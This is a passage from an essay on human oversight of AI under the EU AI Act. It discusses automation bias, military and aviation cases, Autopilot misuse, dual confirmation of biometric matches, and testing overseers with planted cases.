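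The comparison cannot show which service's approach is safer, because it covers a handful of accidents in different wars and does not give how many aircraft each system identified correctly. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so it may not reflect how that crew had trained. The cases do show that trained crews can err in either direction, and that an organisation's habits influence which error they make.

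### Whether trained overseers are enough

Critics of human oversight rules doubt that training and information necessarily make an overseer effective. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. They question whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of only requiring awareness of it. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Lauren Kahn, who worked on both the CSET and the cadet studies, writes that putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security.

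Yet Kahn also defends training. Armed forces can control how their members use a system through training, testing and standing orders, and Kahn suggests they could become better than companies at managing the risks of AI. The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice gives this view some support, though the way cadets are selected may explain that low rate. But the Patriot case is a warning that an organisation with that much control can also spread a bad habit to every crew.

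Hardly anyone in this debate wants untrained overseers, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that technical and human safeguards work best together. The two sides disagree mainly about how much safety a regulator can assume once overseers are trained. Better training should fix failures caused by poor training, but even excellent training will leave much of the problem in place if overseers fail because nobody can watch a nearly perfect machine attentively for hours or check its output in the seconds available.

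Boeing's 737 Max shows the danger of assuming too much about how people will respond when automation fails. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and classified the hazard on the assumption that pilots would respond to a malfunction in a particular way. Two flights crashed and a third narrowly avoided crashing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots on all three flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed. They were professionals, but Boeing had not told them enough about the new software, and general training in automation bias would not have given them that information.

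The AI Act already allows providers to change the design instead, by building oversight measures into the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, the act requires two competent, trained people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them would accept 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 4% (0.20 × 0.20). If they tend to be fooled by the same faces, the figure could be close to 20%, so the second check might add little.

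Working in pairs did not help Skitka's students, but the act requires separate checks, which should make errors more independent. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match can have very serious consequences.

A stricter response is to limit what the AI may do. An army could, for example, allow a system to fire automatically at missiles but never at aircraft, though the system may then sometimes react too late to a real attack. In Kahn's example, safety requires limiting the human instead. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot must keep their hands off the control stick because the computer handles the launch more reliably. Neither example supports giving a person the final decision in every case. Who gets the final decision should depend on whether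 the person or the machine makes fewer serious mistakes at that task, and whether each can catch the other's mistakes.

### Does familiarity count as competence?

None of these rules mentions age or treats growing up with technology as a qualification. Article 26 requires training as well as competence, so a deployer could not appoint a 22-year-old as an overseer solely because they had used chatbots for ten years. The omnibus describes AI literacy as starting with education and continuing throughout life, which suggests that people have to learn it deliberately.

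Article 4 leaves more room for assumptions. Organisations must take account of their staff's "technical knowledge, experience, education and training" when choosing how to support AI literacy. An employer might decide that young recruits who use AI every day need less training, but the wording equally allows for giving them more, since experience can also make people overconfident. Familiarity is a poor predictor of good judgement, so excusing young staff from training would be risky, though the article does not clearly rule it out.

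Drivers in the United States need a licence, but they don't need to pass an exam or hold a certificate to use driver-assistance features, which their cars may gain through a software update. They can therefore learn to use these features through experience alone. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which untrained drivers began to misuse or misunderstand such systems after only a few trips. In another study, people who had first used a more capable system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. Knowing the product well did not necessarily help. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote after testing its Autopilot that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

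In its early investigations of Autopilot, the US road safety regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding. These would help, but a driver who knows exactly what a system cannot do can still look away from the road, so the standards need to test behaviour as well as understanding.

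### What a test of overseers could look like

An organisation could test its overseers by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work. For example, a benefits office could take old cases that it had since checked thoroughly, attach correct AI recommendations to some and incorrect ones to others, and record which recommendations each officer accepted. This would not affect claimants, because the office would discard the officers' decisions on the test cases.

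Real errors would be a poor substitute for planted ones. If an officer reviews 50 cases a day and the AI is wrong in 1% of them, the officer will see about ten errors in 20 working days, and the office may never learn which cases they were. The logs that Article 26 requires deployers to keep might show how often officers overrode the AI, but not whether they were right to. Planting one wrong recommendation a day would give 20 known errors in the same period, and errors would still be rare enough that officers would not be unusually alert.

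The planted cases must include correct recommendations, or an officer could pass by rejecting everything. Suppose an officer accepts 19 of 20 correct recommendations and 4 of 20 wrong ones. The acceptance rates are 95% and 20%, so discrimination is 75 percentage points. This result is good but uncertain, because the officer might accept about 8% to 42% of wrong recommendations in the long run. If the officer accepted 20 of 100 wrong recommendations, the range would narrow to between 13% and 29%. If each officer saw one planted error a day, the office could assess a team within weeks but would need about five months to assess one person.

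Some planted cases should contain a problem that the AI has not flagged, to measure omission errors. Officers should also judge a sample of cases without AI. If an officer does badly on those too, the main problem is skill at the task, which a course on automation bias is unlikely to fix. If an officer does well alone but follows the AI's mistakes, the office could change how it presents the advice or give the officer practice with similar errors. The office would have to repeat the test after a major update, because a new model may fail in different ways.

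Setting a pass mark is harder, because accepting one wrong recommendation in five might be tolerable for parking permits but not for air strikes. If even the best officers miss too many errors, the office should not rely on human review to make that use of AI safe.

The AI Act does not require such a test, but the "necessary competence" that Article 26 requires of overseers would be a natural basis for one. The omnibus provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. These guidelines could recommend that deployers measure how overseers respond to right and wrong outputs before the duties apply in December 2027.
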